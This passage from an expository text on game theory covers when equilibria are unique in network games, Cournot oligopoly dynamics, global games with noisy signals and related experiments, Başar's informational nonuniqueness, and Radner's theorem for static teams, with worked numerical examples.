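The spectral norm is the largest factor by which G can stretch a list of numbers. It applies to complements, substitutes and mixtures of the two. The largest row sum is the total influence on the most influenced agent, and it helps mainly with one-way links. The lowest eigenvalue applies to two-way links and substitutes, with further restrictions if each agent chooses several numbers. All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the last row, the links form no cycle, so the agents can act in order and the equilibrium is unique however strong the influence.

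A model of a race between two agents illustrates how conservative such a bound can be. Each agent works harder as the other does, up to a point, and then becomes discouraged. In the version that Parise and Ozdaglar compute, the row-sum condition guarantees a unique equilibrium only while the strength of influence is below 0.2. The equilibrium remains unique until about 0.49, where two more appear in which one agent works much harder than the other.

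If agents respond to the average over a large population, the network may hardly matter for uniqueness. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) proves uniqueness for N agents when the strength of influence times the network's largest eigenvalue is less than N times the concavity of the payoffs. No link has a weight above 1, so the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed N. The equilibrium is therefore unique on every network with two-way links if influence is weaker than the concavity. Less is known when agents choose from a finite list instead of a range of numbers. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) shows when equilibria exist in one such class of games on particular networks, but it leaves uniqueness open and suggests the lowest eigenvalue as a starting point.

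### Four firms in one market

The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described firms that choose how much to produce while the market sets the price. Suppose there are four firms without costs, and the price is 10 minus their total output. Firm i produces uᵢ and earns uᵢ·(10 − total output). If the other three produce R in total, its best output is 5 − R/2, or zero if that is negative. When all four produce the same amount u, this gives u = 5 − 3u/2, so u = 2. The price is then 2, and each firm earns 4.

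This is a network game with substitutes, in which every firm is linked to every other and δ = ½. The network's lowest eigenvalue is −1, so the equilibrium is unique. Its largest is 3, and ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so simultaneous best responses don't converge. Starting from zero, every firm responds with 5. The others' outputs then total 15, so each firm responds with 0, and outputs keep alternating between 5 and 0.

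If the firms instead reply in turn, each taking account of the latest outputs, they approach the equilibrium.

| After round | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 33.20 |
| 2 | 2.81 | 2.66 | 1.95 | 1.29 | 38.95 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 1.72 | 39.85 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 2.14 | 1.93 | 39.97 |

The last column explains why. The game has the potential

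φ(u) = 10·(sum of outputs) − (sum of squared outputs) − (sum of uᵢuⱼ over all pairs of firms).

The terms of φ that contain uᵢ add up to firm i's profit, so when one firm changes its output, φ changes by the same amount as that firm's profit. The function is strictly concave, with a maximum of 40 at (2,2,2,2). When one firm switches to its best response while the others keep their outputs fixed, φ rises by at least the square of that firm's change in output. Since φ cannot exceed 40, the squares of all these changes sum to at most 40. The changes must therefore shrink to zero, and the outputs can settle only where every firm is already making its best response, which happens only at (2,2,2,2).

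When the firms move together, φ need not rise. Starting from zero, one firm moving alone to 5 would raise φ by 25. When all four do so at once, φ falls from 0 to −50, because each firm chose its step assuming the others would stay put. Smaller steps avoid the problem. If every firm moves halfway to its best response each time, each firm's output goes 0, 2.5, 1.875, 2.03 and so on towards 2.

Each additional firm adds to the overshoot. With n firms, the largest eigenvalue of the best-reply map has size (n − 1)/2, which is ½ for two firms and 1 for three. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) trace the result to a 1960 paper by Theocharis, who found the equilibrium stable with two sellers, oscillating with three and unstable with more. Others corrected and qualified it the following year. *Rational expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis problem* (Puu, 2006) shows that the two-period cycle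 arises because firms wrongly expect last period's outputs to continue.

Taking turns does not guarantee convergence in general, because the convergence argument depends on the potential. Parise and Ozdaglar use the four-firm game, with every output divided by five, and change one agent so that it produces more when the others produce more. In the original units, agent 1 now chooses 5 plus 1.5 times the others' total. The influences between agent 1 and the others are no longer equal in both directions, so there is no potential, but Rosen's condition still holds and the equilibrium is unique. Replying in turn from zero, the agents choose 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63 in the first round, as before. Agent 1 then jumps to 11.56, and the other three drop to zero. With nobody else producing, agent 1 returns to 5, the others respond with 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63, and the cycle repeats.

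## How information changes the number of equilibria

The previous section's conditions for a unique equilibrium restrict payoffs and assume that every agent knows the state. Even with fixed payoffs, the number of equilibria depends on what the agents know. A game with two equilibria can have only one when each agent has its own slightly different estimate of the state, and a game with one equilibrium can have infinitely many when a player remembers more. In all the examples below, every policy profile leads to exactly one joint action, so multiple equilibria come from the payoffs and beliefs, not from the closed-loop equation.

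### Investing on a noisy signal

Two agents decide at the same time whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, and staying out pays 0. If both agents know θ, investing is best when θ is above 1 and staying out is best when θ is below 0, whatever the other agent does. When θ is between 0 and 1, each agent wants to do what the other does, so there are two pure equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

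Now suppose agent i sees only a private signal xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Before seeing its signal, an agent considers every value of θ equally likely. This "flat prior" has infinite total weight, so it is not a true probability distribution, but it gives well-defined beliefs once a signal arrives. An agent with signal x believes that θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ, and that the other agent's signal is normally distributed around x with standard deviation √2·σ. The second standard deviation is larger because both agents' errors contribute to it.

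Economists call this a global game. The example comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), and the derivation follows *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000).

Suppose the other agent invests exactly when its signal is above a cutoff k. An agent with signal x expects θ to be x on average, and it loses 1 if the other stays out. Its expected payoff from investing is therefore

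x − Φ((k − x)/(√2·σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This payoff rises with x, so the best response is also a cutoff policy. Call its cutoff b(k), the signal at which the payoff is zero. If both agents use the same cutoff in equilibrium, then b(k) = k. Setting x = k gives k − Φ(0) = 0, and since Φ(0) = ½, the cutoff is ½ whatever σ is.

Equilibria in which the agents use other kinds of policy might still exist. To rule them out, we eliminate policies that no sensible agent would use, then those that make no sense against the remaining policies, and so on. An agent with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing even if the other invests, so it stays out. An agent with a signal above 1 invests even if the other stays out.

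In the next round, each agent can rely on the other to stay out on signals below 0. At best for an investor, the other invests on every signal above 0. Even then, investing is better than staying out only on signals above b(0), so agents with lower signals stay out. At worst, the other stays out on every signal below 1. Investing is still better on signals above b(1), so agents with those signals invest. For σ = 0.1, the rounds go as follows.

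| Round | Agents stay out below | Agents invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.530 |

Both columns converge to a cutoff that satisfies b(k) = k, and the only such cutoff is ½. Every equilibrium policy survives the elimination, so there is one equilibrium, apart from what an agent does at a signal of exactly ½. Less noise slows the convergence but doesn't change the limit. Near ½, each round closes about a quarter of the remaining distance when σ = 0.1, and about 3% when σ = 0.01. The function b is a contraction for every σ above 0, but its contraction factor approaches 1 as the noise disappears.

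If σ = 0, the process never starts when θ is between 0 and 1. If two agents both know that θ is 0.3, and each knows that the other knows it, they have no reason to consider what happens below 0. With noise, an agent with signal 0.3 has to consider that the other may have seen 0.15, and that an agent who saw 0.15 would consider signals below 0.

The cutoff remains ½ for any number of agents when the payoff from investing is θ − 1 + l, where l is the fraction of the others who invest. Morris and Shin point out that an agent can find the right action without any of this reasoning. It estimates θ from its signal, supposes that every value of l between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff.

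For games with two players and two actions, van Damme and Carlsson proved that vanishing noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose action is best for an agent who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. When θ is between 0 and ½, neither agent invests, although both would gain if both did. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions, provided that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. In these larger games, however, the selected equilibrium may depend on how the noise is distributed.

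A unique equilibrium lets economists work out the effect of a change in the payoffs. In an example from Morris and Shin, lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a project. A lender who renews receives 1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. A lender who withdraws receives collateral worth κ. The project fails if the fraction who withdraw exceeds θ/z, where z is a fixed number. A lender who considers every fraction equally likely believes the project will succeed with probability θ/z, and so renews only if θ is above zκ. More collateral protects each lender if the project fails but also makes failure more common. When κ is small, the second effect is larger, so extra collateral reduces the value of the debt.

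### What public signals do

The flat prior matters more than it seems to. Suppose instead that everyone sees a public signal y and that, given y, θ is normally distributed around y with standard deviation τ. An agent with private signal x then estimates θ as a weighted average of the two,

(σ²y + τ²x)/(σ² + τ²).

Let κ now stand for a cutoff in this estimate. Morris and Shin show that κ is an equilibrium cutoff if

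κ = Φ(√γ·(κ − y)), where γ = σ²(σ² + τ²)/(τ⁴(σ² + 2τ²)).

The right-hand side is the probability that the other agent stays out, as judged by an agent whose own estimate is exactly κ. Its maximum slope in κ is √(γ/2π). If γ is at most 2π, the slope never exceeds 1, so there is one solution for every y. If γ is larger, some values of y give several solutions. The table shows examples with σ = 0.1.

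| Public noise τ | Public signal y | Equilibrium cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93 |

In the last row, an agent whose estimate is 0.07 can be almost sure that the other's estimate is higher, because the public signal is 0.5. If the other agent invests whenever its estimate is above 0.07, it will almost certainly invest, and this supports the low cutoff as an equilibrium. The same reasoning in reverse supports the high cutoff. A public signal can have this effect even when it is less accurate than the private ones, because both agents see it and know that the other sees it. With σ = 0.1, several equilibria become possible once τ falls below about 0.17.

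Public news has a large effect even when the equilibrium is unique. In the first three rows, changing y by 0.1 moves the cutoff by 0.23, because bad news makes each agent expect the other to be cautious. Morris and Shin cite Chwe's study of Super Bowl television advertising prices. Advertisers of goods that people buy partly because others do, such as computers and beer, paid a premium for a large audience, while advertisers of batteries did not.

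A visible action can also serve as a public signal. In *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022), followers with private signals watch whether a leader invests. If they see the leader invest, several equilibria remain even as the noise vanishes. Copying the leader becomes the followers' only reasonable policy if their signals are noisy enough.

### Choosing the perturbation to get the answer

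Noise removed one of the investment game's two equilibria, but a different departure from common knowledge could have removed the other. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) show this for the same game in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, adapting an example by Ariel Rubinstein.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4 and turns out to be 0.4, so the expected payoff from investing is 0.4 minus the probability that the other agent stays out. Agent 1 learns the value of θ, and if it is 0.4, agent 1's computer sends a message to agent 2's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, but each message is lost with probability ½, which ends the exchange. The agents then choose whether to invest, each knowing only how many messages its own computer has sent or received.

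If θ is −0.4, agent 1 stays out. If agent 2 has received no message, the probability that θ is −0.4 is ⅔, so agent 2 stays out too. If agent 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation, the probability that its message got lost is ⅔, and in that case agent 2 stays out. Agent 1's expected payoff from investing is therefore at most 0.4 − ⅔, which is negative, so it stays out. The same calculation applies after any number of messages, so the agents never invest, even when each knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on for a hundred levels.

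Now replace −0.4 with 1.2, a state in which investing is always best. If agent 2 has received no message, it believes θ is probably 1.2 and invests. At every later step, an agent believes with probability at least ⅔ that the other will invest. The expected payoff from investing is therefore at least 0.4 − ⅓ > 0, so both agents always invest. After many messages, the agents' beliefs in the two cases differ only at very high levels, yet their actions are opposite.

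Weinstein and Yildiz prove this in general for finite models. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination, as both actions do here when everybody knows that θ is 0.4. For any rationalizable action and any finite level of beliefs, there is a model with almost the same beliefs up to that level in which only that action survives. An analyst who knows only finitely many levels of the agents' beliefs therefore cannot justify a prediction that rules out a rationalizable action.

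One reply is that the second story is not close to the original game, because the wrong state, 1.2, had a probability of one half at the start. Kajii and Morris count a perturbation as small only if the original payoffs are very likely from the start. At θ = 0.4, some perturbations that are small in this sense select staying out, the risk-dominant choice, but none selects investing. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that this standard suits situations that really had an earlier stage with commonly known probabilities. Often there was no such stage, and the modeller invented it to describe people's current beliefs. So the case for the cutoff of ½ is stronger for a lottery or a recurring auction than for a currency crisis without precedent.

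The theorem also assumes that, for every action, the model allows some state in which that action is best whatever the others do. Penta generalised the result to settings without this assumption. *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) gives conditions for a similar theorem when players act over time.

### What people do in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the theory in 25 sessions with 15 participants each. In every round, participants chose between a safe option that paid T and a risky one that paid Y if enough others chose it and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer others had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in 12 each participant saw a private number within 10 of it. For the most common version of the game, the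 table gives the average value of Y above which the risky option succeeded.

| Safe payment T | Possible cutoffs if Y is public | Theory with private signals | Observed, public | Observed, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 76 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 50 to 76 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

In theory, groups that saw Y could have settled on cutoffs across a wide range, but their cutoffs varied about as little from session to session as those of the other groups, so having several equilibria did not make behaviour less predictable. Across all sessions, cutoffs were only 2.45 points lower with public information. The theory for private signals was close when T was 20 but far off when T was 50, where participants took more risk than it predicts.

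Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the noise. Their 202 participants played in pairs for 50 rounds. The risky option cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded. For most values of θ, it succeeded only if both players chose it. θ averaged 50 and varied widely, so players started with only weak shared information about its value.

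| Standard deviation of the signal | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | several equilibria | 21.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 |

Over 90% of the participants in these sessions with noisy signals used cutoffs, as the theory predicts, but more precise signals made them bolder when they should have become more cautious. Without noise, 77% used the efficient cutoff of 18 rather than the risk-dominant cutoff of 36. When Szkup and Trevino asked participants in further sessions what they expected, participants overestimated the chance that their partner would take the risk if signals were precise and underestimated it if signals were noisy. The pairs stayed together for all 50 rounds, which could have encouraged cooperation, but cutoffs were similarly efficient in a check where partners changed every round.

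People may also reach the predicted cutoff through a simple belief about what others will do. In symmetric games, the global-game prediction is the same as the best response to believing that the share of other players choosing a given action is equally likely to take any value. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) used asymmetric players, for whom the two predictions differ, and found that the simple belief predicted individual choices better.

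### When remembering more creates equilibria

In a game that unfolds over time, extra information can change the number of equilibria even if it tells nobody anything new. The control theorist Tamer Başar discovered this in *A Counterexample in Linear-Quadratic Games* (1974), after three publications had claimed that games with linear dynamics and quadratic losses have only linear equilibrium policies. He called the effect informational nonuniqueness. The example below uses the simplest version of the game from Başar's *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory* (2026).

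Two players want to bring a number x close to zero without moving it much themselves. It starts at x₀, which both know. Player 1 chooses u₀ and player 2 chooses v₀ at the same time, and then player 1 moves again:

x₁ = x₀ + u₀ + v₀ and x₂ = x₁ + u₁.

Player 1 wants to minimise x₂² + u₀² + u₁², and player 2 wants to minimise x₂² + v₀². In the last step, player 1 does best by going halfway to zero, u₁ = −x₁/2. But suppose it remembers x₀ and uses the policy

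u₁ = −x₁/2 + p(x₁ − m),

where p is any fixed number and m is the value that x₁ takes in equilibrium. As long as x₁ equals m, the extra term is zero and costs player 1 nothing. Since v₀ depends only on x₀, player 1 can predict x₁ exactly, and this policy is a best response for every p.

Player 2's best response does depend on p. If player 2 raises x₁ by a little, x₂ rises by ½ + p times as much, so at the minimum v₀ = −(½ + p)·m/2. Player 1's best first move is u₀ = −m/2. Substituting both into the equation for x₁ gives

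m = 4x₀/(7 + 2p).

Every p except −3½ therefore gives a different equilibrium. For x₀ = 7, some of them are:

| p | u₀ | v₀ | x₁ | u₁ | x₂ | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| ½ | −1.75 | −1.75 | 3.5 | −1.75 | 1.75 | 9.19 | 6.13 |
| 3½ | −1 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 10½ | −0.5 | −5.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 30.5 |

With a large p, player 1 threatens to push x₂ further from zero, which is worse for both players, if player 2 does less than its share of the work and x₁ ends up above m. Player 2 therefore does nearly all the work. Player 1 never has to carry out the threat, and would not want to, because once x₁ has occurred, its best move is still to go halfway to zero. Only the equilibrium with p = 0 remains if we require player 1's policy to be best at every x₁, including those that should never occur. Such an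 equilibrium is called subgame perfect.

The threat requires memory, because m depends on x₀. If player 1 forgot x₀ before its last move, it could not tell whether x₁ was the expected value. Among linear policies that must work for every x₀, only p = 0 would remain.

When p = ½, the two terms with x₁ cancel, so player 1 fixes both moves at the start and ignores x₁. Anyone who knows x₀ and the policies can calculate x₁, so seeing it adds no information in equilibrium, but it still makes threats possible. *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions Under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations* (Sanjari, Basar and Yuksel, 2023) examines when equilibria carry over between such informationally equivalent versions of a game. In general they do not if the players' goals differ, but the equilibria of the two versions can become nearly the same in games with very many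 players, where no single player has much influence on the others.

The equilibria may differ in cost as well as in policy. *Properties of Nash Solutions of a Two-Stage Nonzero-Sum Game* proves that, in a two-stage game where both players have dynamic information, the pair of equilibrium costs is unique only if the game is equivalent to a team problem or a zero-sum game.

### Noise that reaches every state

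Başar's remedy is to add a random disturbance w, so that x₁ = x₀ + u₀ + v₀ + w. It has mean zero and a positive probability of falling in any interval, however remote. Now every value of x₁ can occur without anybody deviating, so player 1 sometimes has to carry out its threat. Completing the square shows what this costs:

x₂² + u₁² = x₁²/2 + 2(u₁ + x₁/2)².

With the policy above, the last term is 2p²(x₁ − m)², whose expected value is 2p² times the variance of w. This is positive for every p other than 0, however small the variance, so player 1 would switch to −x₁/2. The argument also rules out nonlinear threats. Given u₁ = −x₁/2, the first moves solve two linear equations, whose only solution is the one with p = 0. With normally distributed noise, the equilibrium policies do not depend on the variance, so they stay the same as it approaches zero.

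To rule out other equilibria, the noise has to be able to produce every state. If w were uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a value of x₁ more than 1 away from m could occur only if somebody had deviated. Player 1 could threaten an extreme reaction to such values without lowering its own equilibrium payoff. Even a small deviation by player 2 would then risk triggering that reaction, so other equilibria could survive.

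This noise makes every state possible without changing what either player knows. In a global game, by contrast, each agent receives its own noisy signal and is unsure what the others have seen. Başar's result covers any number of players and nonlinear dynamics, provided that the disturbances at different times are independent. An equilibrium policy then uses only the current state. If each state depends on the two before it, *Informational uniqueness of closed-loop Nash equilibria* (1985) gives a procedure for finding an equilibrium free of informational nonuniqueness, though the equilibrium policies may need the players' full memory.

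If player 1 can commit to a policy in advance, it may prefer the version without noise. Player 2 then has to take the threat seriously, and player 1 can bring its loss as close to zero as it likes by choosing a large enough p. Başar used this to solve leader-follower games that researchers in the 1970s had considered intractable.

Noise removes only the equilibria that depend on redundant information. Others may come from the payoffs and dynamics. *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* (Bressan and Nguyen, 2016) studies games that never end, with a one-dimensional state, linear dynamics and discounted quadratic costs. Such a game typically has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, even when policies can use only the current state.

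## Teams whose information is fixed in advance

Player 1's threat in Başar's game works because player 1 sees the effect of player 2's action and the two players want different things. In a static team, by contrast, the agents share one payoff and none of them can affect what another sees. Every policy profile gives exactly one joint action in each state, so all that remains is to find the best profile.

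### Marschak's problem

Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, credit Marschak with formulating this problem. Agent i sees yᵢ, which depends only on the state, and chooses uᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ). The team wants to minimise its average cost,

J(γ) = E[c(ω, γ₁(y₁), …, γ_N(y_N))],

where c is the cost (a payoff with its sign reversed) and E is the average over the states. People in an organisation usually control different actions, know different things and have different goals. As Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, explains, team theory sets aside the difference in goals to keep the mathematics manageable. The same model fits networks of computers that each decide whether to run a new task or pass it on, which is the application that interested de Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete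 Action Spaces*.

The agents cannot solve the problem separately, because agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 will do at each observation agent 2 might have made. With finitely many observations and actions, we could compare all the profiles, but their number grows very quickly. Two agents, each with twenty possible observations and two actions, have 2⁴⁰ profiles, about 1.1 trillion. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

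Person-by-person optimality is much easier to check, because we can take one agent and one observation at a time and ask whether another action would lower the average cost.

### Two agents who should both switch

Suppose the earlier team, whose agents see nothing, earns 2 at (A,A), 1 at (B,B) and 0 otherwise. Both (A,A) and (B,B) are still person-by-person optimal, because the team gains by leaving (B,B) only if both agents switch to A.

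To see what is wrong with the shape of this payoff, let the agents randomise, choosing A with probabilities p and q. The average payoff is

2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

If both agents raise their probability together from 0 to 1, the payoff falls from 1 to ⅔ at p = q = ⅓ and then rises to 2. At either endpoint, neither agent can detect the other endpoint by changing only its own probability, because the payoff is a straight line in p when q is fixed, and in q when p is fixed. At p = q = ⅓ both lines are flat, so this profile is also person-by-person optimal, although it is worse than both endpoints.

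In general, randomising cannot help a static team. Yüksel and Saldi prove this even for a coin that all the agents see, provided that the coin is independent of the state and the observations. The expected cost with a coin is an average over the profiles that the coin might select, and at least one of those profiles has a cost no higher than that average.

### Radner's theorem

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Radner proved in 1962 that if the cost is convex and smooth in the joint action, then, under some technical conditions, a person-by-person optimal profile is optimal for the team. If the cost is strictly convex, meaning that the line lies above the graph everywhere between its ends, the optimal profile is also unique, except for what agents do at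 observations that have probability zero.

The proof compares a person-by-person optimal profile γ* with any other profile γ by moving gradually from one to the other. For each t between 0 and 1, let agent i choose

(1 − t)·γᵢ*(yᵢ) + t·γᵢ(yᵢ),

and let F(t) be the team's average cost. Then F(0) is the cost of γ* and F(1) is the cost of γ. This step requires that an agent who can take two actions can also take every action between them. It also uses the fact that the team is static. Because yᵢ is the same whatever the others do, each agent can follow the mixed rule, and in each state the joint action moves along a straight line as t increases. If agent 2 saw agent 1's action, changing agent 1's policy would also change agent 2's observation, and the path could bend.

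The cost is convex along a straight line in every state, and an average of convex functions is convex, so F is convex. Its slope at the start is

F′(0) = Σ E[cᵢ(ω, u*)·(γᵢ(yᵢ) − γᵢ*(yᵢ))],

where the sum runs over the agents, u* is the joint action under γ*, and cᵢ is the rate at which the cost rises with agent i's action. This formula uses smoothness, which ensures that the slope when all the agents move together is the sum of the slopes when each moves alone. No agent can lower the cost by moving alone, so every term is at least zero, and so is F′(0). A convex function that does not fall at the start never falls later, so F(1) ≥ F(0), which means that γ costs at least as much as γ*.

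If the cost is strictly convex, two optimal profiles γ and γ* can differ only with probability zero. If they prescribed different actions with positive probability, the profile halfway between them would have a lower average cost than either, so neither would be optimal.

Smoothness is essential even if the cost is strictly convex. Suppose two agents see nothing and the cost is

2|u₁ − u₂| + (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)².

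The best joint action is (1,1), which has cost 0. At (0,0) the cost is 2. An agent who moves up alone by a small amount d reduces its own squared term by 2d − d² but adds 2d for the mismatch, so the total cost rises by d². If both move up together, there is no mismatch and the cost falls. Every joint action (t,t) with t between 0 and 2 is person-by-person optimal, because the added mismatch term outweighs any reduction an agent can get by moving alone.

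The theorem also fails when the actions are whole numbers. Suppose two computers have two tasks to process between them, and the cost is

4(u₁ + u₂ − 2)² + (u₁ − u₂)².

If the two computers can divide a task, the only person-by-person optimal choice is one task each. If they cannot, (2,0) and (0,2) are also person-by-person optimal, each with a cost of 4. Starting from (2,0), the cost rises to 5 if the first computer drops a task or the second adds one. Moving a task from the first computer to the second would lower the cost to zero, but both computers would have to change their choices.

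De Waal and van Schuppen replace convexity with multimodularity, a similar condition for functions of whole numbers, which this cost satisfies. For two agents without uncertainty, a person-by-person optimal choice is optimal if passing one unit from either agent to the other does not lower the cost. The choice (2,0) fails this test. They also study a team with three possible states, where each agent can recognise only one of them. Given any person-by-person optimal profile, their method shows which direction to search for the best one.

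### Weaker conditions

Radner's conditions ensure that the averages in the proof exist. The average cost must be bounded below. It must also stay finite when each agent moves its policy slightly towards or away from any alternative whose average cost is finite, a condition Radner called local finiteness. Local finiteness holds automatically when the cost is quadratic and the observations are normally distributed, but Ui notes that it is not easy to verify in general.

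Some useful costs can violate it. A designer who wants to guard against rare large losses might minimise the average of an exponential, such as e^(s·x²), where x is an error and s > 0. If x has a standard normal distribution, this average is 1/√(1 − 2s) for s < ½ and infinite otherwise. Responding a little more strongly to an observation could therefore turn a finite average into an infinite one.

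Krainak, Speyer and Marcus (1982), in *Static team problems*, dropped local finiteness and required only that each term in F′(0) be well defined and finite for every alternative profile with a finite cost. Under this condition, they proved that rules that are linear apart from a constant are optimal when the cost is the exponential of a quadratic and all the variables are jointly normal.

Yüksel and Saldi weakened the convexity assumption by requiring the cost to be convex only after averaging over everything that remains unknown when the agents pool their observations. The cost need not be convex in every state, because the agents cannot respond to differences between states that none of them can detect.

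In their example, ω is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each of two agents chooses a number between 1 and 2. The cost is (u₁ − 2)² + (u₂ − 2)² if ω is at most 0.9, and √(1 + u₁) + √(1 + u₂) if it is larger. Square roots are not convex, so Radner's theorem does not apply. But the agents learn only whether ω is below 0.1. If it is not, the possible states include a large region where the cost is quadratic and a small one where it contains square roots. Agent i's contribution to the average cost from these states is

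0.8(uᵢ − 2)² + 0.1√(1 + uᵢ),

which is strictly convex. The theorem therefore applies to the averaged cost. The unique best policy is to choose 2 if ω is below 0.1 and about 1.98 otherwise. If the agents could tell when ω was above 0.9, the square roots would no longer be averaged away.

Yüksel and Saldi also show that J can be convex in the policies only if the cost is convex after averaging over everything that is not common knowledge among the agents.

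### Two noisy observations of one number

A quadratic cost with normal variables allows an exact solution. Let θ, ε₁ and ε₂ be independent standard normal variables, so each has mean 0 and variance 1. Agent i sees yᵢ = θ + εᵢ, and the cost is

c = (u₁ + u₂ − θ)² + u₁² + u₂².

The agents want their actions to add up to θ, but each action is costly in itself. To find agent 1's best response, we set its average marginal cost to zero, given what it sees:

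u₁ = ½·E[θ | y₁] − ½·E[u₂ | y₁].

The observation y₁ is half signal and half noise, so agent 1's best estimate of θ is y₁/2. Agent 1 cannot predict ε₂, so its best estimate of y₂ is also y₁/2. If agent 2 uses the rule u₂ = b₂y₂, agent 1's best response is therefore u₁ = b₁y₁, with

b₁ = ¼ − ¼b₂.

The same equation holds with the agents exchanged, and the solution is b₁ = b₂ = 0.2. Under these rules, u₁ + u₂ − θ equals −0.6θ + 0.2ε₁ + 0.2ε₂, whose mean square is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. Each action has a mean square of 0.08, so the total cost is 0.60.

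So far we have only found a pair of linear rules that are best responses to each other. Because the cost is strictly convex, Radner's theorem implies that no other pair of rules, linear or not, does as well. Ho and Chu show more generally that in any static team with a strictly convex quadratic cost and jointly normal variables, the best rules are linear apart from a constant, and their coefficients are the unique solution of a system of linear equations. According to Başar (1975), Hartman extended Radner's result to teams in which chance determines which observations an agent receives.

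The table compares the best rules under different information.

| What the agents see | Best rule for each agent | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 |
| both see y₁ | y₁/6 | ⅔ ≈ 0.67 |
| agent 1 sees y₁, agent 2 sees y₂ | 0.2 times its own observation | 0.60 |
| both see y₁ and y₂ | (y₁ + y₂)/9 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| both see θ | θ/3 | ⅓ ≈ 0.33 |

Extra information never raises a team's lowest possible cost, because the agents can ignore it. Pooling the two observations lowers the cost from 0.60 to 0.56. With one observation each, the team does better if the observations are different. If both agents act on y₁, its noise shifts both actions the same way, whereas separate errors partly cancel in the sum. Ui discusses a result by Crémer that, for two agents, identical information is better than independent information of the same quality if each agent wants to do more when the other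 does more. It is worse if each wants to do less when the other does more, as in this example.

### How private noise weakens the dependence

If both agents know θ, agent 1's best response is u₁ = θ/2 − u₂/2, so it lowers its action by ½ when agent 2 raises its own by 1. With private observations, agent 1 lowers its coefficient b₁ by only ¼ when agent 2 raises b₂ by 1. Agent 1 still wants to offset half of agent 2's action, but it can predict only half of the part that depends on y₂.

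Repeated replies therefore converge faster. In the table, both agents start with a coefficient of 0 and keep replying to each other's latest rule.

| Round | Coefficient on θ, if both see θ | Coefficient on the agent's own observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.2031 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.1992 |
| limit | 0.3333 | 0.2 |

Each round halves the distance to the limit if the agents know θ and cuts it to a quarter if they don't. In general, the reply slope is half the correlation between the two observations, so it approaches zero as the noise grows.

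Noise weakens an agent's response only to the part of the other's action that depends on private information. Suppose agent 2 adds a constant to its rule, so that u₂ = b₂y₂ + k. Agent 1 can predict the constant perfectly and subtracts k/2, however noisy the observations are. The replies are a contraction with factor ½ over all policies, linear or not, for any distribution of θ and the noise with finite variance, because the change an agent expects in the other's policy is never larger, in mean square, than the actual change.

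The constant becomes important if the individual actions are free and the cost is just (u₁ + u₂ − θ)². This cost is convex but not strictly convex. If both agents know θ, they can divide it in any way they like, so agent 1 can use any rule f(θ) as long as agent 2 chooses θ − f(θ). With private observations, the best rules are

u₁ = y₁/3 + k and u₂ = y₂/3 − k

for any constant k. Private noise has removed nearly all of the ambiguity, because neither agent can offset a response to something that it does not see. But the agents can still offset a constant, so the best profile is not quite unique.

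### Games that can be solved as teams

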